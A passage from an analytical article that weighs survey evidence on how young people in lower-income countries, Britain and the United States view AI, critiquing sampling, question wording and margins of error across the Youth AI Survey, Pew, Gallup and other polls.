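Most respondents could avoid the worst of the language problems by writing to the chatbot in English, since they had completed a survey in a European language. AI can also help people with their English. In the Indian survey, 46% used it to learn or translate languages, and 16% named better English or writing as their best experience with it. A 22-year-old woman in Odisha told the foundation that she asks for explanations in both English and Odia, her own language. But switching to English doesn't solve every problem. Some Youth AI Survey respondents called the tools "Americanised", and 87% of the foundation's respondents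 said AI sometimes or often fails to fit local needs.

In the Stuff version of their article, Barford and colleagues name Masakhane as one effort to improve matters. Masakhane is a network of researchers, many of them African, who create data and tools for African languages. Its members took part in both of the 2025 tests. For an earlier project, *MasakhaNER 2.0* (2022), they worked with native speakers to mark the names of people, places and organisations in news articles in 20 languages, including Shona and Luganda. Developers can use such data to train a model or find where it fails. The amount is still tiny compared with the English text used to train a large model.

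Among the foundation's respondents, 23% preferred talking to typing, and recorded speech could help people like them. In February 2026 Google released an open collection of speech in more than 22 African languages, including Luganda and Shona, according to a staff digest by the research organisation IDinsight (2026). The African institutions that worked on the collection keep ownership of the data.

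## What the respondents hope for and what worries them

Barford and colleagues report that nearly 80% of respondents to the Youth AI Survey are hopeful about AI for learning, and half are hopeful about its effect on employment and economic opportunities. Respondents have mixed feelings about pay, which worries between 32% and 50% of them, depending on the country.

### Learning, work and pay

An earlier survey of the general public found much the same order of hopes, so having higher hopes for learning than for jobs isn't unique to the young adults in the Youth AI Survey. According to the World Economic Forum's *Emerging Economies More Optimistic about Artificial Intelligence, Survey Finds* (2022), the polling company Ipsos asked people in 28 countries, both rich and poor, which parts of life AI would improve. Ipsos ran the survey before ChatGPT existed. Education and learning tied with entertainment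 for first place at 77%, while 53% of people expected better incomes and 47% better employment.

The difference has a practical explanation. A student who asks a chatbot to explain a formula can tell the same evening whether it helped, but getting a better job also depends on whether employers are hiring.

The meaning of the percentages depends on how the researchers worded the questions. The article's charts have headings such as "How will your income be affected by AI?", but its text doesn't quote the answer options. If respondents chose between a better, worse or unchanged income, the 32% to 50% are people who expect to earn less. If they rated how concerned they were, the figure also includes people who think a loss is possible but unlikely. The result on work is unclear for a different reason, which is that "employment and economic opportunities" combines two things. A tailor might expect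 AI to bring her customers but not to help her find a job with an employer.

Some of the people who are hopeful about learning must also worry about their income. If 70% of a country's respondents expect better learning and 50% worry about their income, the two groups add up to 120%, so at least 20% belong to both. The same can't be concluded about work and income. Where half are hopeful about jobs and half worry about pay, they could be the same people or different people. Finding out which would require each person's answers to both questions.

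Barford and colleagues describe attitudes to AI's future role in working life as broadly positive in "almost every" lower-income country, which implies at least one exception, but they don't name it. Chance could account for much of the 18-point spread in worry, from 32% to 50%. Ten random samples of 164 people each, all from populations where 41% were worried, would typically produce a gap of about 12 points between the highest and lowest results.

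The two published figures for education do not fit the headline well. If the "more than seven in ten" for lower-income countries were 74%, the remaining respondents would have to be more hopeful than the average of nearly 80%. Those respondents include people from dozens of countries besides Britain, so this would not show that the British were the most hopeful. The two figures may also be nearly equal, or refer to different periods, since the lower-income figure is for "the near future".

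### Family, friends and free time

The article's opening sentence also claims greater optimism about social lives, but its text gives no percentage to support this. Restless Development's launch summary reports more concern about online safety and misinformation. The only respondent the charity quotes on family life, a 26-year-old student in urban Zimbabwe, feared that AI would leave families "less connected".

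The claim is a comparison, so these worries don't refute it. If, for example, 40% of respondents in the ten countries and 25% of those in Britain expected AI to improve their social lives, the ten countries would be more positive on that question even though most people in both places had doubts. But neither the article's text nor the launch summary gives such a pair of figures.

The scope of "social lives" also matters. The World Economic Forum reported that 77% of respondents in the Ipsos survey expected AI to improve entertainment, but only 50% expected it to improve personal and family relationships. A survey about leisure could therefore produce a much higher figure if it asked about films and games than if it asked about friends and parents.

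### What the sentiment analysis can detect

Barford and colleagues also ran a sentiment analysis. According to Stuff, it found that respondents were most positive in Tanzania and Zambia, where young women were more positive than young men. In sentiment analysis, a program usually scores each text from negative to positive. The simplest programs add up the scores that a dictionary gives for each word. Others are language models trained on texts that people labelled as positive or negative. Researchers can then average the scores by country or sex.

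The article doesn't say which kind of program the researchers used or which answers they analysed. Possible errors are easiest to see with a dictionary-based program. The first two answers below are from respondents, but the third answer and all the scores are made up.

| Answer | Words with a score | Total |
|---|---|---|
| "AI is scary but helpful too" | scary (−2), helpful (+2) | 0 |
| "We can no longer think for ourselves" | none | 0 |
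| I hate having no data for AI | hate (−3) | −3 |

The woman in Nepal who finds AI both scary and helpful gets the same score as someone with no opinion. The Ugandan student's complaint is serious but contains no negative words. The third person wants more AI and gets the lowest score. A recent language model would probably interpret all three answers correctly, but if it had to give each one a single score, the Nepali answer would still score near the middle.

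A single scale from negative to positive may not be enough to describe how people feel about AI. Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2020) described public feeling about AI in eight countries with the four words of their title, *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*. A single scale puts "exciting" and "useful" at the same end, although someone can find AI useful but dull, and it has no obvious place for "futuristic".

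Language differences may also distort the comparison between countries. Angolans probably answered in Portuguese and most of the others in English, and a program may give higher scores to one language than the other. A program trained on American product reviews may also misclassify answers in Ugandan English. The researchers could check this by having people from each country label a few hundred answers by hand and comparing those labels with the program's. If the labels matched equally well in every country, the ranking would be more credible.

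Sentiment analysis can treat thousands of answers consistently, and it lets people write what they think instead of picking from a researcher's list. It is better at finding broad differences than at explaining them.

Zambia's high score may have little to do with AI. According to the South African news site IT-Online, the African Youth Survey found that young Zambians' confidence in their country's direction rose by 32 percentage points since 2024, while concern about employment fell by 41 points. People who feel better about the future may also write more warmly about technology. In Tanzania, respondents used AI widely and reported some of its largest effects on finding work, so their positive answers may reflect their experience with AI.

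The result for women is weaker evidence, because even if men and women felt the same in both countries, women would come out ahead in both about one time in four by chance. The result also contrasts with the survey's finding that young women expressed more concern than young men in most of the ten countries. Both findings could be right if women in Tanzania and Zambia have stronger hopes and stronger worries than men, or if these two countries are exceptions.

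### Data, company power and independent thinking

Barford and colleagues found that daily users worried most about who owns their data and how much power AI companies have. Data ownership was also the biggest concern of young women in most of the ten countries. When someone asks a chatbot about an illness or pastes in a CV, the company may store the conversation and use it to train later models, on terms that few people read.

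The two worries are connected. Meta AI and Claude, the respondents' most common tools, both belong to American companies. A Zambian customer who objects to how one of these companies handles her messages has little influence over it, and her government may not have much more.

Restless Development also lists misinformation and AI's environmental impact among the prominent concerns. Some respondents worried about the welfare of AI workers, such as the people who label examples or sort through violent material so that models can learn to avoid it. Companies have hired many of them in Kenya, Uganda and India, so some respondents may know people who do this work or have done it themselves. Others feared that AI would further marginalize their languages.

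The article's text gives few percentages for these worries in the ten countries. It uses the phrase "strongly concerned" for one British result, which suggests that respondents rated their concern on a scale. If so, readers need to know which levels of concern a figure includes. If 30% of a group were strongly concerned and another 40% slightly concerned, it would be fair to report either 30% or 70% as concerned.

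Of all the worries, the loss of independent thinking conflicts most directly with the hope for better learning. The 21-year-old Ugandan who felt that young people can no longer think for themselves was a student, and students are among those most likely to benefit from AI as a tutor. The Zimbabwean student quoted by the charity thought that relying on AI makes people lazy. Both opinions are consistent with the 80% figure, because students can get a good explanation of a topic from a chatbot and still be tempted to skip the exercises that would have helped them learn it.

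Both remarks come from individuals, so they don't show how common the worry is. Chukura (2026), in *What happens when a generation learns to think with AI*, cites a survey of more than 1,200 American students by the research organisation RAND, in which 67% believed that AI use was harming their critical thinking. Many young Africans may share the two students' worry, but American students are a poor guide to opinion in Uganda.

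### Why daily users worry more

Barford and colleagues found that respondents who used AI more often worried more about data ownership, company power, the environment and the welfare of AI workers. The one exception was mental health, which worried non-users slightly more than daily users.

That exception may be due to chance, because the group that never uses AI is small. If it made up 5% of the sample, it would have about 93 people, and even with random sampling the margin of error would be 10 percentage points. If the difference is real, daily users may have found AI less harmful to their mental health than they had feared, or people who worry about their mental health may avoid AI.

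Restless Development attributes the general pattern to frequent use exposing people to "risks and warnings" they would not otherwise know about. This is plausible for misinformation, since someone who uses a chatbot every day will eventually notice a mistake. It may also hold for data ownership, because apps ask users to accept privacy terms. But people don't see how much electricity a data centre uses or the conditions data labellers work in when they ask for help with an essay. They must have learned about those problems from the news, a course or other people.

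Alternatively, well-informed people may both use AI more and worry more. The table uses 200 imaginary respondents to show how this could produce the pattern even if use had no effect on worry. In each row, daily users are as likely to be worried as other respondents, at 60% for the well informed and 30% for the less informed.

| | Daily users | Of whom worried | Other respondents | Of whom worried |
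|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 80 | 48 | 20 | 12 |
| Less informed | 40 | 12 | 60 | 18 |
| Total | 120 | 60 (50%) | 80 | 30 (38%) |

Daily users are 12 points more worried overall, purely because more of them are well informed. The researchers could look for this effect in their data by comparing daily users with other respondents who have the same education and rate their AI knowledge equally highly. The alternative explanation would be more likely if the gap disappeared, while the researchers' own would gain support if it remained, though self-rated knowledge is a rough measure and frequent use may itself make people better informed.

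The gender results don't easily fit simple versions of either explanation. Young men used AI more for most purposes and rated their knowledge of it higher, yet young women were more concerned in most of the ten countries. Women may face some risks more often than men, such as harassment with fake sexual images. According to Restless Development, women reported greater safety concerns.

Changes over time in the United States also suggest that use isn't the only cause of worry. In the RAND survey, the share of students who used AI for homework rose from 48% to 62% in ten months, while the share who thought it was harming their critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%, according to Chukura. That would fit either explanation. But Gizmodo's *Gen Z's Use of AI Is Plateauing* reports that in a Gallup poll of more than 1,500 people aged 14 to 29, scepticism increased over a year, even among daily users,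 while use did not. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) mentions an uncertain job market and talk of AI disrupting entry-level work. Such news could worry people whether or not they use AI more.

The way the partners recruited respondents may have created the link between AI use and worry. Their call asked whether readers were worried about the future of AI, so it may have attracted worried people as well as keen users. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 young adults, split equally into worried users, unworried users, worried non-users and unworried non-users, use and worry are unrelated. If 10% of each group fill in the form, except for the unworried non-users, of whom only 2% do, the sample has 25 people from each of the first three groups and 5 unworried non-users. Half of the users in the sample are worried, compared with 83% of the non-users (25 out of 30).

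This kind of recruitment would make non-users look more worried than they are, yet the partners found that non-users were less worried than users. The real link between use and worry may therefore be stronger than it appears in the survey. However, recruiting through student societies or campaign groups could have exaggerated the link if their members both use AI a lot and discuss its dangers.

Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, a survey of 25 countries, seems to contradict the link. People who use the internet less often were particularly likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, as were women and people with less education. Internet use and AI use usually go together, though they aren't the same.

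The two surveys probably got different results because they asked different questions. Pew asked people to weigh concern against excitement, while the Youth AI Survey asked only how concerned they were. A daily user might rate her worry at 7 out of 10 and her excitement at 9, while a non-user might rate them at 4 and 2. The daily user is more worried, as in the Youth AI Survey, but Pew would count only the non-user as more concerned than excited. Daily users' greater worry therefore doesn't make them pessimists, since they may also be more excited about AI.

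### Rules from governments

Most respondents saw AI safety as more a matter of governance than of technology. Barford and colleagues write that respondents "overwhelmingly" wanted governments, not technology companies, to set the rules on AI and privacy. At the launch, the partners said respondents called most strongly for better governance, privacy protection and stronger regulation, ahead of restrictions on access.

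These preferences fit the respondents' main worries. Training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests doesn't settle who owns the conversation, but a law can do so by giving people a right to see and delete what a company holds about them. Unsurprisingly, people who study with AI every day also want safer tools rather than fewer.

Respondents can prefer governments to companies without trusting governments. A young Ugandan, for instance, could remember the government cutting off internet access during the 2021 election and still think that elected politicians should write the rules. Respondents might have preferred an independent regulator or an international body if the form had offered one.

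Trust in government does seem to be high in India. Pew found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the largest share in any country it surveyed, compared with 22% in Greece, according to IT-Online. That result covers adults in general, so it doesn't depend on who followed a charity's link.

*Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, from Melbourne Business School, describes a study that seems harder to reconcile with the demand for stronger rules. People in emerging economies were more likely than those in advanced economies to consider existing AI rules adequate, and had more confidence in industry to act in the public interest, even after the researchers allowed for age and education. But people in emerging economies could be more satisfied with the rules than people in advanced economies and still mostly want stronger ones. The Youth AI Survey's respondents also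 use AI unusually often, and the frequent users among them were the most worried about company power.

Other research with young people in poorer countries has found a similar mix of hope and demand for public action. The Global Campaign for Education's *Opportunities, Risks, and Challenges of EdTech and AI in Education* (2025) reports broad agreement that AI could improve learning but might deepen inequality without strong public policy. The organisation campaigns for public education, so the people it consulted may have been more likely than most to favour government action.

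### The partners' recommendations

According to Restless Development's summary, the partners recommend that governments write AI rules that suit their own country and young people's needs. They also want governments to protect personal data, improve online security and teach people to check AI answers. Their other recommendations are to open free digital spaces with public Wi-Fi, tie the price of data to local incomes and fund more research on how young people use AI.

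The partners want companies to prevent social, employment and environmental harms, charge people on low incomes less and give priority to local languages and cultures. They also want companies to develop ethical AI tools that tackle the lack of jobs for young people.

The recommendations on data prices and languages have the strongest evidence, because respondents described both obstacles from experience. The recommendations leave open who would pay. If a government caps the price of data, phone companies may delay building masts in rural areas, where they earn least. A subsidy would avoid that but would compete with schools and clinics for public money. Public Wi-Fi costs less per person in towns than in scattered villages, so it would mainly help urban people, like most of the survey's respondents.

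Lessons in checking AI's answers could reduce the harm from misinformation, but they wouldn't address data ownership, the concern that daily users ranked highest. Addressing that concern requires law. One recommendation, which is for companies to implement "programmes, policies and laws" against harm, is confused on this point, because companies can't pass laws and the respondents did not want them to set the rules.

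The proposal for AI tools that tackle unemployment has the least support in the survey. Such tools can match people with vacancies or help them write applications, but where there are too few jobs, the tools may mostly change who gets hired. A tool that helped people start businesses could add jobs, but few respondents so far earn money from AI.

Speakers at the launch also discussed who should make these decisions. According to Restless Development, Titiksha Vashist, co-founder of the Pranava Institute, a research organisation in New Delhi, argued that young people should help design AI systems and policies from the start, instead of commenting once others have decided. Lindsay Madejski of Google said the company already involves them through user research, advisory panels and product testing. Those methods can improve a product, but the company still sets the rules.

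## How young people in Britain and the United States answer

The Youth AI Survey's only direct evidence about "western peers" comes from its British respondents. Restless Development and Barford and colleagues report four results for this group, but no British percentages for hope about learning, work or social life. Larger polls in Britain and the United States partly fill that gap. They show widespread worry about jobs, though many British students also expect AI to improve their own work.

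### The survey's British respondents

According to Restless Development, AI's reported effect on finding work and earning income was smallest in the United Kingdom. However, a graduate whom AI has not helped find a job may still expect it to help in the next five years.

Young people in Britain also commonly gave personal ethics as a reason for not using AI. According to Restless Development, Joseph Liban said at the survey's launch that the problem in Britain was trust rather than access. The contrast may partly reflect how the survey asked about obstacles. If respondents had to name only their main obstacle, Britons would choose ethics more often simply because few of them struggle to pay for data. A Ugandan with the same ethical doubts might have chosen the price of data instead.

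Barford and colleagues write in Stuff that young British men felt more negative about AI and work than young men in the other countries. They give no percentages, so readers can't tell whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. With a random sample of 80 men, the margin of error on a single British percentage alone would be about 11 points.

The only British result with percentages concerns data ownership, about which 68% of young women and 29% of young men were strongly concerned. Without the number of British men and women, the uncertainty of this 39-point gap depends on an assumption. If the British group had about 164 people, the highest possible average for the eleven countries, an equal split would give some 80 of each sex. For a random sample the margin of error on the gap would then be:

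1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 80 + 0.29 × 0.71 / 80) = 0.143, or 14 percentage points

The table repeats the calculation for other assumed group sizes.

| Women | Men | Margin of error on the gap | Plausible range for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 14 points | 25 to 53 points |
| 60 | 20 | 23 points | 16 to 62 points |
| 30 | 30 | 23 points | 16 to 62 points |
| 10 | 10 | 40 points | −1 to 79 points |

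Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap unless the British group was tiny. The true gap could still be much smaller than 39 points. Researchers who compare men and women on many concerns in eleven countries will naturally quote a striking difference, and the most striking differences in small groups tend to be exaggerated. Self-selection may add to the exaggeration. In DSIT's *Children's wellbeing online* (2026), which Savanta prepared for the British government, young people who volunteered their views held stronger opinions than those in the representative sample. A similar effect here would inflate the number of "strongly concerned" answers.

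The gap is weak evidence about optimism in any case. Data ownership was also young women's biggest concern in most of the ten countries, but Barford and colleagues give no percentage for these women, so British women may be more worried than Zambian or Nepali women, or about equally worried.

### The source behind "western peers"

The "western peers" link on allAfrica leads to a TIME article about a poll of American teenagers. The polling company YouGov and the Center for Youth and AI, a youth-led advocacy group, surveyed 1,017 people aged 13 to 18 in the summer of 2024. The poll included no British respondents and was more than a year and a half old when the Youth AI Survey began.

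Its main finding was that 80% of the teenagers thought it extremely or somewhat important for lawmakers to address the risks of AI. It also found that 59% worried about misinformation and 47% worried that advanced AI might escape human control. The closest the report comes to supporting the comparison is a remark by Jason Hausenloy, who co-founded the advocacy group. He told TIME that early use of AI had not turned into "full-throated optimism".

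TIME mentions no question about whether AI would improve the teenagers' job prospects or social lives. Nearly two-thirds said they considered AI when planning a career, but they could have done so out of hope or fear. The teenagers favoured AI-generated art, film and music by 57% to 26%. They wanted political action, but the Youth AI Survey's respondents also overwhelmingly wanted governments to make the rules. The linked poll is therefore poor support for the article's opening claim, and there is better evidence, most of it more recent.

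### Young Americans

The strongest American evidence is Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*. From 22 to 28 June 2026, Pew surveyed 3,488 adults from a panel that it recruits by drawing home addresses at random, which makes this a probability sample.

Pew asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Among adults under 30, 55% were more concerned, 11% were more excited, and roughly a third felt both equally. The table shows how their answers have changed.

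| Year | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | 25% |
| 2022 | 29% | 19% |
| 2023 | 42% | 17% |
| 2024 | 39% | 19% |
| 2025 | 47% | 14% |
| 2026 | 55% | 11% |

If about 400 of the 3,488 respondents were under 30, the margin of error on the latest figure, 55%, would be roughly 5 points. Some of the rise since 2025 could be due to chance, but the 24-point rise since 2021 could not. Young Americans used to be clearly less concerned than older ones, but they are now about as concerned as most of them.

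They have also become gloomier about employment. In 2026, 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 61% in 2024. Among adults of all ages, only 5% expected more jobs.

There is little evidence on social life, but earlier Pew research found that adults under 30 were the most likely of any age group to think AI would be bad for society and for them personally, and that they largely expected it to make connecting with others harder. This fits the article's claim about Western pessimism, but there is no figure for friendships or family life in the ten countries to compare it with.

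Gallup's 2026 survey of Americans aged 14 to 29 found that 49% agreed AI made them curious, 42% anxious, 31% angry, 22% excited and 18% hopeful. Excitement had fallen by 14 points in a year and hopefulness by nine. The 82% who did not agree that AI made them hopeful include people who neither agreed nor disagreed.

Young Americans in the Gallup poll used AI much less than the Youth AI Survey's respondents did. Only 22% used it daily, compared with 64.4%, and 38% of these daily users were hopeful. For the overall figure to be 18%, about 12% of the others must have been hopeful:

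(18% − 0.22 × 38%) / 0.78 = 12%

If 64% of the Americans had been daily users, and each group had kept its views, the overall share would have been:

0.64 × 38% + 0.36 × 12% = 29%

A different mix of users could thus raise hopefulness by 11 points, a large effect, but most young Americans would still not call themselves hopeful. Heavy AI use among respondents to the Youth AI Survey probably explains some, but not all, of their optimism.

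Daily users were the most concerned group in the Youth AI Survey, but Gallup found the opposite. Among Americans who never use AI, 60% felt anxious about it and 59% felt angry, compared with 28% and 18% of daily users. The surveys asked different questions, which may again explain the contrast, since a student can object to a company keeping her conversations without feeling anxious when she uses the app.

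Many young Americans doubt that AI helps them learn. In the Gallup poll, 46% agreed that it could speed up their learning, down seven points from a year before. Eight in ten thought it likely to make learning harder in the future, but the question was about AI "designed to mainly complete tasks faster", wording that suggests shortcuts. Even so, Pew Research Center (2026) found in autumn 2025 that 54% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had used a chatbot for help with schoolwork.

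In Gallup's poll, 48% of employed respondents thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed the benefits, up from 37% in 2025. Only 15% thought the opposite. The Pew and Gallup results are strong evidence that young Americans have a mostly negative view of AI in general and of its effect on employment.

### Young Britons and their own work

The British survey closest in time to the Youth AI Survey is King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026). The polling company Opinium interviewed 1,002 people aged 16 to 29 in April 2026, a month after the Youth AI Survey, and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, ethnicity, work status and education. This was not a probability sample, but the weighting corrects for several traits that the Youth AI Survey may not have corrected for.

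Of these young people, 69% were very or somewhat worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Asked to choose between statements, 56% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment, while 22% said it would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. The rest didn't know. 57% thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within five years.

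Opinium also interviewed 1,000 university students, who were just as worried about job losses (68%). Yet 60% of the male students and 51% of the female students agreed that AI would improve their own work, which is about 55% overall if the sexes were equal in number. Since 55% of the students also expected far more jobs to disappear than to be created, at least a tenth must then have held both opinions.

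The students' answers about their own work are the British evidence that fits the article's headline least well. Half of the Youth AI Survey's respondents expected AI to improve their employment and economic opportunities, no higher than the share of British students who expected it to improve their work. Students are a fairer comparison than all young Britons, because most of the survey's respondents had finished high school or university. The questions differ, since better work could mean writing essays faster rather than getting a better job. Still, well-educated young people in Britain may be about as hopeful for themselves as those in the ten countries, even if they are gloomy about the labour market.

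Male students were more positive than female students on several questions. For example, 58% of the men thought AI was positive for the United Kingdom, compared with 38% of the women. This makes it less likely that young British men are unusually hostile to AI, but it doesn't contradict Barford and colleagues, who compared British men with men in other countries.

*More than half 16-25 year olds fear AI will impact their job* (Coyle, 2026) reports a YouGov poll for the King's Trust, a charity that helps young people into work. Over half of respondents were worried about AI's effect on their future job security. Coyle describes this as a rise of "ten per cent" in a year, which could mean ten percentage points or a smaller increase, such as from 50% to 55%. The article gives no sample size. Respondents also had other worries, and 73% said the state of the economy made them anxious about their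 careers.

### Teenagers who are not worried

Younger Britons appear more optimistic in polls. *What UK Teenagers think in 2026* (Forrest, 2026) describes a survey by the polling company Survation for two BBC services. Survation interviewed 2,087 people aged 13 to 18 online in July 2026 and weighted the answers by age, sex and region. It found that 66% were not worried about AI and 28% were, while 77% felt positive about their own future.

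Two-thirds of respondents had no worries, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that young people in rich countries generally dread AI. But they aren't necessarily enthusiastic about it, since 39% of those in the same poll thought AI tools should be banned for under-16s.

Nominet (2026), the company that runs the .uk internet domain, reports that more than half of young Britons say AI makes life better. Its data come from an Opinium survey of 2,018 children aged 8 to 17 in November 2025, weighted to be nationally representative. *Google survey finds UK teens use AI weekly, still trust parents* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google surveyed more than 6,000 British teenagers and two-thirds use AI at least a couple of times a week. Google, which sells AI products, calls the teenagers "curious and optimistic", but this is its own description rather than a percentage who said they were optimistic.

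All three polls mainly cover people too young for the Youth AI Survey. A 14-year-old who uses a chatbot for homework has different reasons to think about AI than a 26-year-old who has applied for 80 jobs. The teenagers' answers are therefore stronger evidence against broad statements about young people in the West than against a claim about adults aged 18 to 35.

### Why the percentages can't be subtracted

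Question wording alone can change answers considerably, so subtracting a Western figure from a Youth AI Survey figure does not reliably measure a gap in optimism. In the King's College London poll, for example, only 22% of the 1,002 young people chose the statement that AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates. In the same interview, Opinium also asked them about a specific good outcome. When asked how likely it was that AI would eliminate 90 million jobs worldwide and create nearly double that number, 41% said very or fairly likely.

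Answers about worry depend just as much on wording. Survation found 28% of British teenagers worried about AI, whereas Opinium found 69% of Britons aged 16 to 29 worried about the economic impact of job losses caused by AI. Some of that 41-point difference must come from age, but the questions also differed. Survation asked about AI in general, while Opinium asked how worrying a specific harm was. Survation asked for reasons only afterwards, and 46% of the worried teenagers, or about 13% of all the teenagers, mentioned jobs.

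Neither poll supports a sound comparison with the ten countries, where between 32% and 50% of respondents were concerned about AI's effect on their income. Young Britons look much less worried than young Africans and South Asians based on the 13% figure, and far more worried based on the 69% figure.

Questions about hope for work have the same problem, because they differ in whose work they concern and over what period.

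| Survey | Whose work | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Survey | The respondent's own employment and economic opportunities | Five years | Half expect improvement |
| Pew Research Center, under 30 | All jobs in the United States | 20 years | 73% expect fewer jobs |
| King's College London, aged 16 to 29 | Jobs in general | None given | 56% expect far more jobs lost than created |
| King's College London, students | The respondent's own work | None given | 60% of men and 51% of women expect improvement |

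The Youth AI Survey's 50% isn't directly comparable with Pew's figure for young Americans, 73% of whom predicted fewer jobs. Treating the other 27% as optimists would give a gap of 23 points between the surveys, but that 27% includes people who were unsure or expected no difference, and the 73% includes people who think AI will help them personally. A trainee accountant in Ohio who expects her profession to shrink over 20 years, but also expects her skill with AI to get her promoted within five, would count as a pessimist for Pew and an optimist in the Youth AI Survey.

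The gap between two countries can be measured only by asking similar people the same question in both, and the results don't always show the expected difference. In GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* (2026), 40% of Gen Z (the generation now in their teens and twenties) in the United States called the dangers of AI "very serious", as did 40% in India.

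## What surveys in dozens of countries show

Several polling organisations have asked people in rich and poorer countries the same questions, which is the most direct test of the Youth AI Survey's finding. People in rich countries are more pessimistic about AI on most general questions, but people in poorer countries are often more worried about losing their own jobs.

### How Pew surveyed 37 countries

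*Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports the largest recent comparison of this kind with national samples. Pew Research Center compared adults in high-income and middle-income countries and also looked at differences by age.

*People in Many Countries Now View China More Positively Than the U.S* (Schulman, Silver and colleagues, 2026) appears to describe the interviews outside the United States. Pew Research Center's partners interviewed 42,151 adults in 36 countries by telephone, face to face or online, depending on the country. The fieldwork ran from 8 February to 13 May 2026, overlapping with the Youth AI Survey's. For its 2025 survey, Pew interviewed people face to face in India, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, so they could take part without a phone, mobile data or the ability to read.

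The average national sample in 2026 was 1,171 people (42,151 divided by 36). For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is at most 2.9 percentage points. The true margins are somewhat wider, because face-to-face interviewers usually question several households in the same neighbourhood, and neighbours tend to be alike. The samples are still far larger than the Youth AI Survey's national groups, which averaged at most 164 people.

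Of the ten countries, Pew covered only India, Kenya and Nigeria. It also surveyed Ghana and South Africa. None of its 37 countries is in the World Bank's low-income group, which includes Uganda and Sierra Leone, so its "poorer" countries are all middle-income.

### More jobs or fewer

Pew asked people whether AI would lead to more jobs, fewer jobs or not much difference in their country over the next 20 years, or whether they were not sure. Southern (2026) reports in *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* that people in high-income countries were more likely to expect fewer jobs than people in middle-income ones. The national figures in this table come from АПН's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the results.

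| Country | Expect fewer jobs |
|---|---|
| Australia | 76% |
| South Korea | 76% |
| United States | 71% |
| Greece | 68% |
| Canada | 61% |
| United Kingdom | 61% |
| France | 60% |
| Nigeria | 26% |

The median for all 37 countries was 46%. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) gives the other medians as 9% for more jobs, 13% for not much difference and 25% for not sure.

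The 35-point gap between Britain and Nigeria is much too large to be due to chance. But few Nigerians expected AI to create jobs. Only 27% did, one point more than expected losses, and the remaining 47% chose neither. For two answers to the same question, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √((0.27 + 0.26 − 0.01²) / 1,171) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points

A one-point lead is therefore a tie. Nigeria was also the only country where more people expected job gains than losses, so none of the 37 countries had a majority that expected more jobs.

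TechSpot reports that people expecting fewer jobs outnumbered those expecting more in 34 of the 37 countries, which would leave three exceptions rather than one. The 34 are probably the countries where "fewer jobs" was the most common answer. In Thailand and the Philippines, "not sure" was more common.

"Unsure" answers also affect comparisons within countries. In many middle-income countries, people with higher incomes and more education were more likely to expect job losses, largely because people with lower incomes and less education were more often unsure. In an invented example, 50% of graduates expect fewer jobs and 10% are unsure, while 35% of people with little schooling expect fewer jobs and 40% are unsure. The graduates look 15 points more pessimistic, but among those who gave a definite answer, 56% of graduates (50 out of 90) and 58% of people with little schooling (35 out of 60)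 expect losses.

The Youth AI Survey's respondents are mostly well educated, but this does not necessarily inflate every kind of optimism in the results. In Pew's middle-income countries, educated people are gloomier than their compatriots about the total number of jobs. If the survey's respondents resemble them, they may be gloomier about this too, even though many expect better opportunities for themselves.

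Awareness of AI may also affect attitudes, since people who had heard a lot about it were more worried about jobs. *International Polling Shows Fear of AI Across the World* (Tangermann) reports that in Pew's 2025 survey, 14% of Indians and 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France. Many people in poorer countries were therefore giving a first impression, which could change quickly as they learn more.

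In every country Pew surveyed in 2026, more people expected AI to widen the gap between rich and poor in their country than to narrow it. The share expecting a narrower gap was 10% or less in most countries and highest in Pakistan, at 24%.

### Excitement and concern

Pew also asked people in all 37 countries whether they were more concerned or more excited about AI, the same question it asks Americans. In 2026, a median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited.

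According to АПН, 27% of adults in Ghana and 25% in Nigeria were mainly excited about AI. Although well under half, these shares are high for this question and more than double the 11% that Pew Research Center found among Americans under 30.

News reports differ on how many countries had more people excited than concerned about AI. TechSpot names only Israel, where 29% were mainly excited. АПН also lists Ghana, Nigeria, South Korea and Bangladesh. Both could be right if TechSpot left out countries where the lead was small enough to be due to chance. If АПН is right about Ghana, fewer than 27% of Ghanaians were mainly concerned, compared with 52% of Americans.

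Several countries don't fit a simple division by income. In Brazil, an upper-middle-income country, 52% of adults were mainly concerned, the same share as in the United States. In Bangladesh, a lower-middle-income country like most of the ten, only 10% were mainly excited. In South Korea, a rich country, 21% were mainly excited even though 76% expected fewer jobs. South Koreans evidently don't judge AI only by its expected effect on jobs, and there is no reason to assume that Nigerians or Indians do.

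The 2025 survey of 25 countries showed a similar pattern. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI, compared with half of Americans. About half of adults in Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were also mainly concerned, according to IT-Online.

The 31-point gap between India and the United States is in the share of people who were mainly concerned about AI. The remaining respondents included people who were equally concerned and excited and people who gave no opinion, so the gap does not mean that Indians were 31 points more excited. "Mainly excited" was not the most common answer in any of the 25 countries.

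Pew Research Center reported that a median of 34% were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, three points below the 2026 figure. This is weak evidence of growing concern, because Pew added a dozen countries between the two surveys, which could change the median even if opinion within each country stayed the same.

### The young and the old

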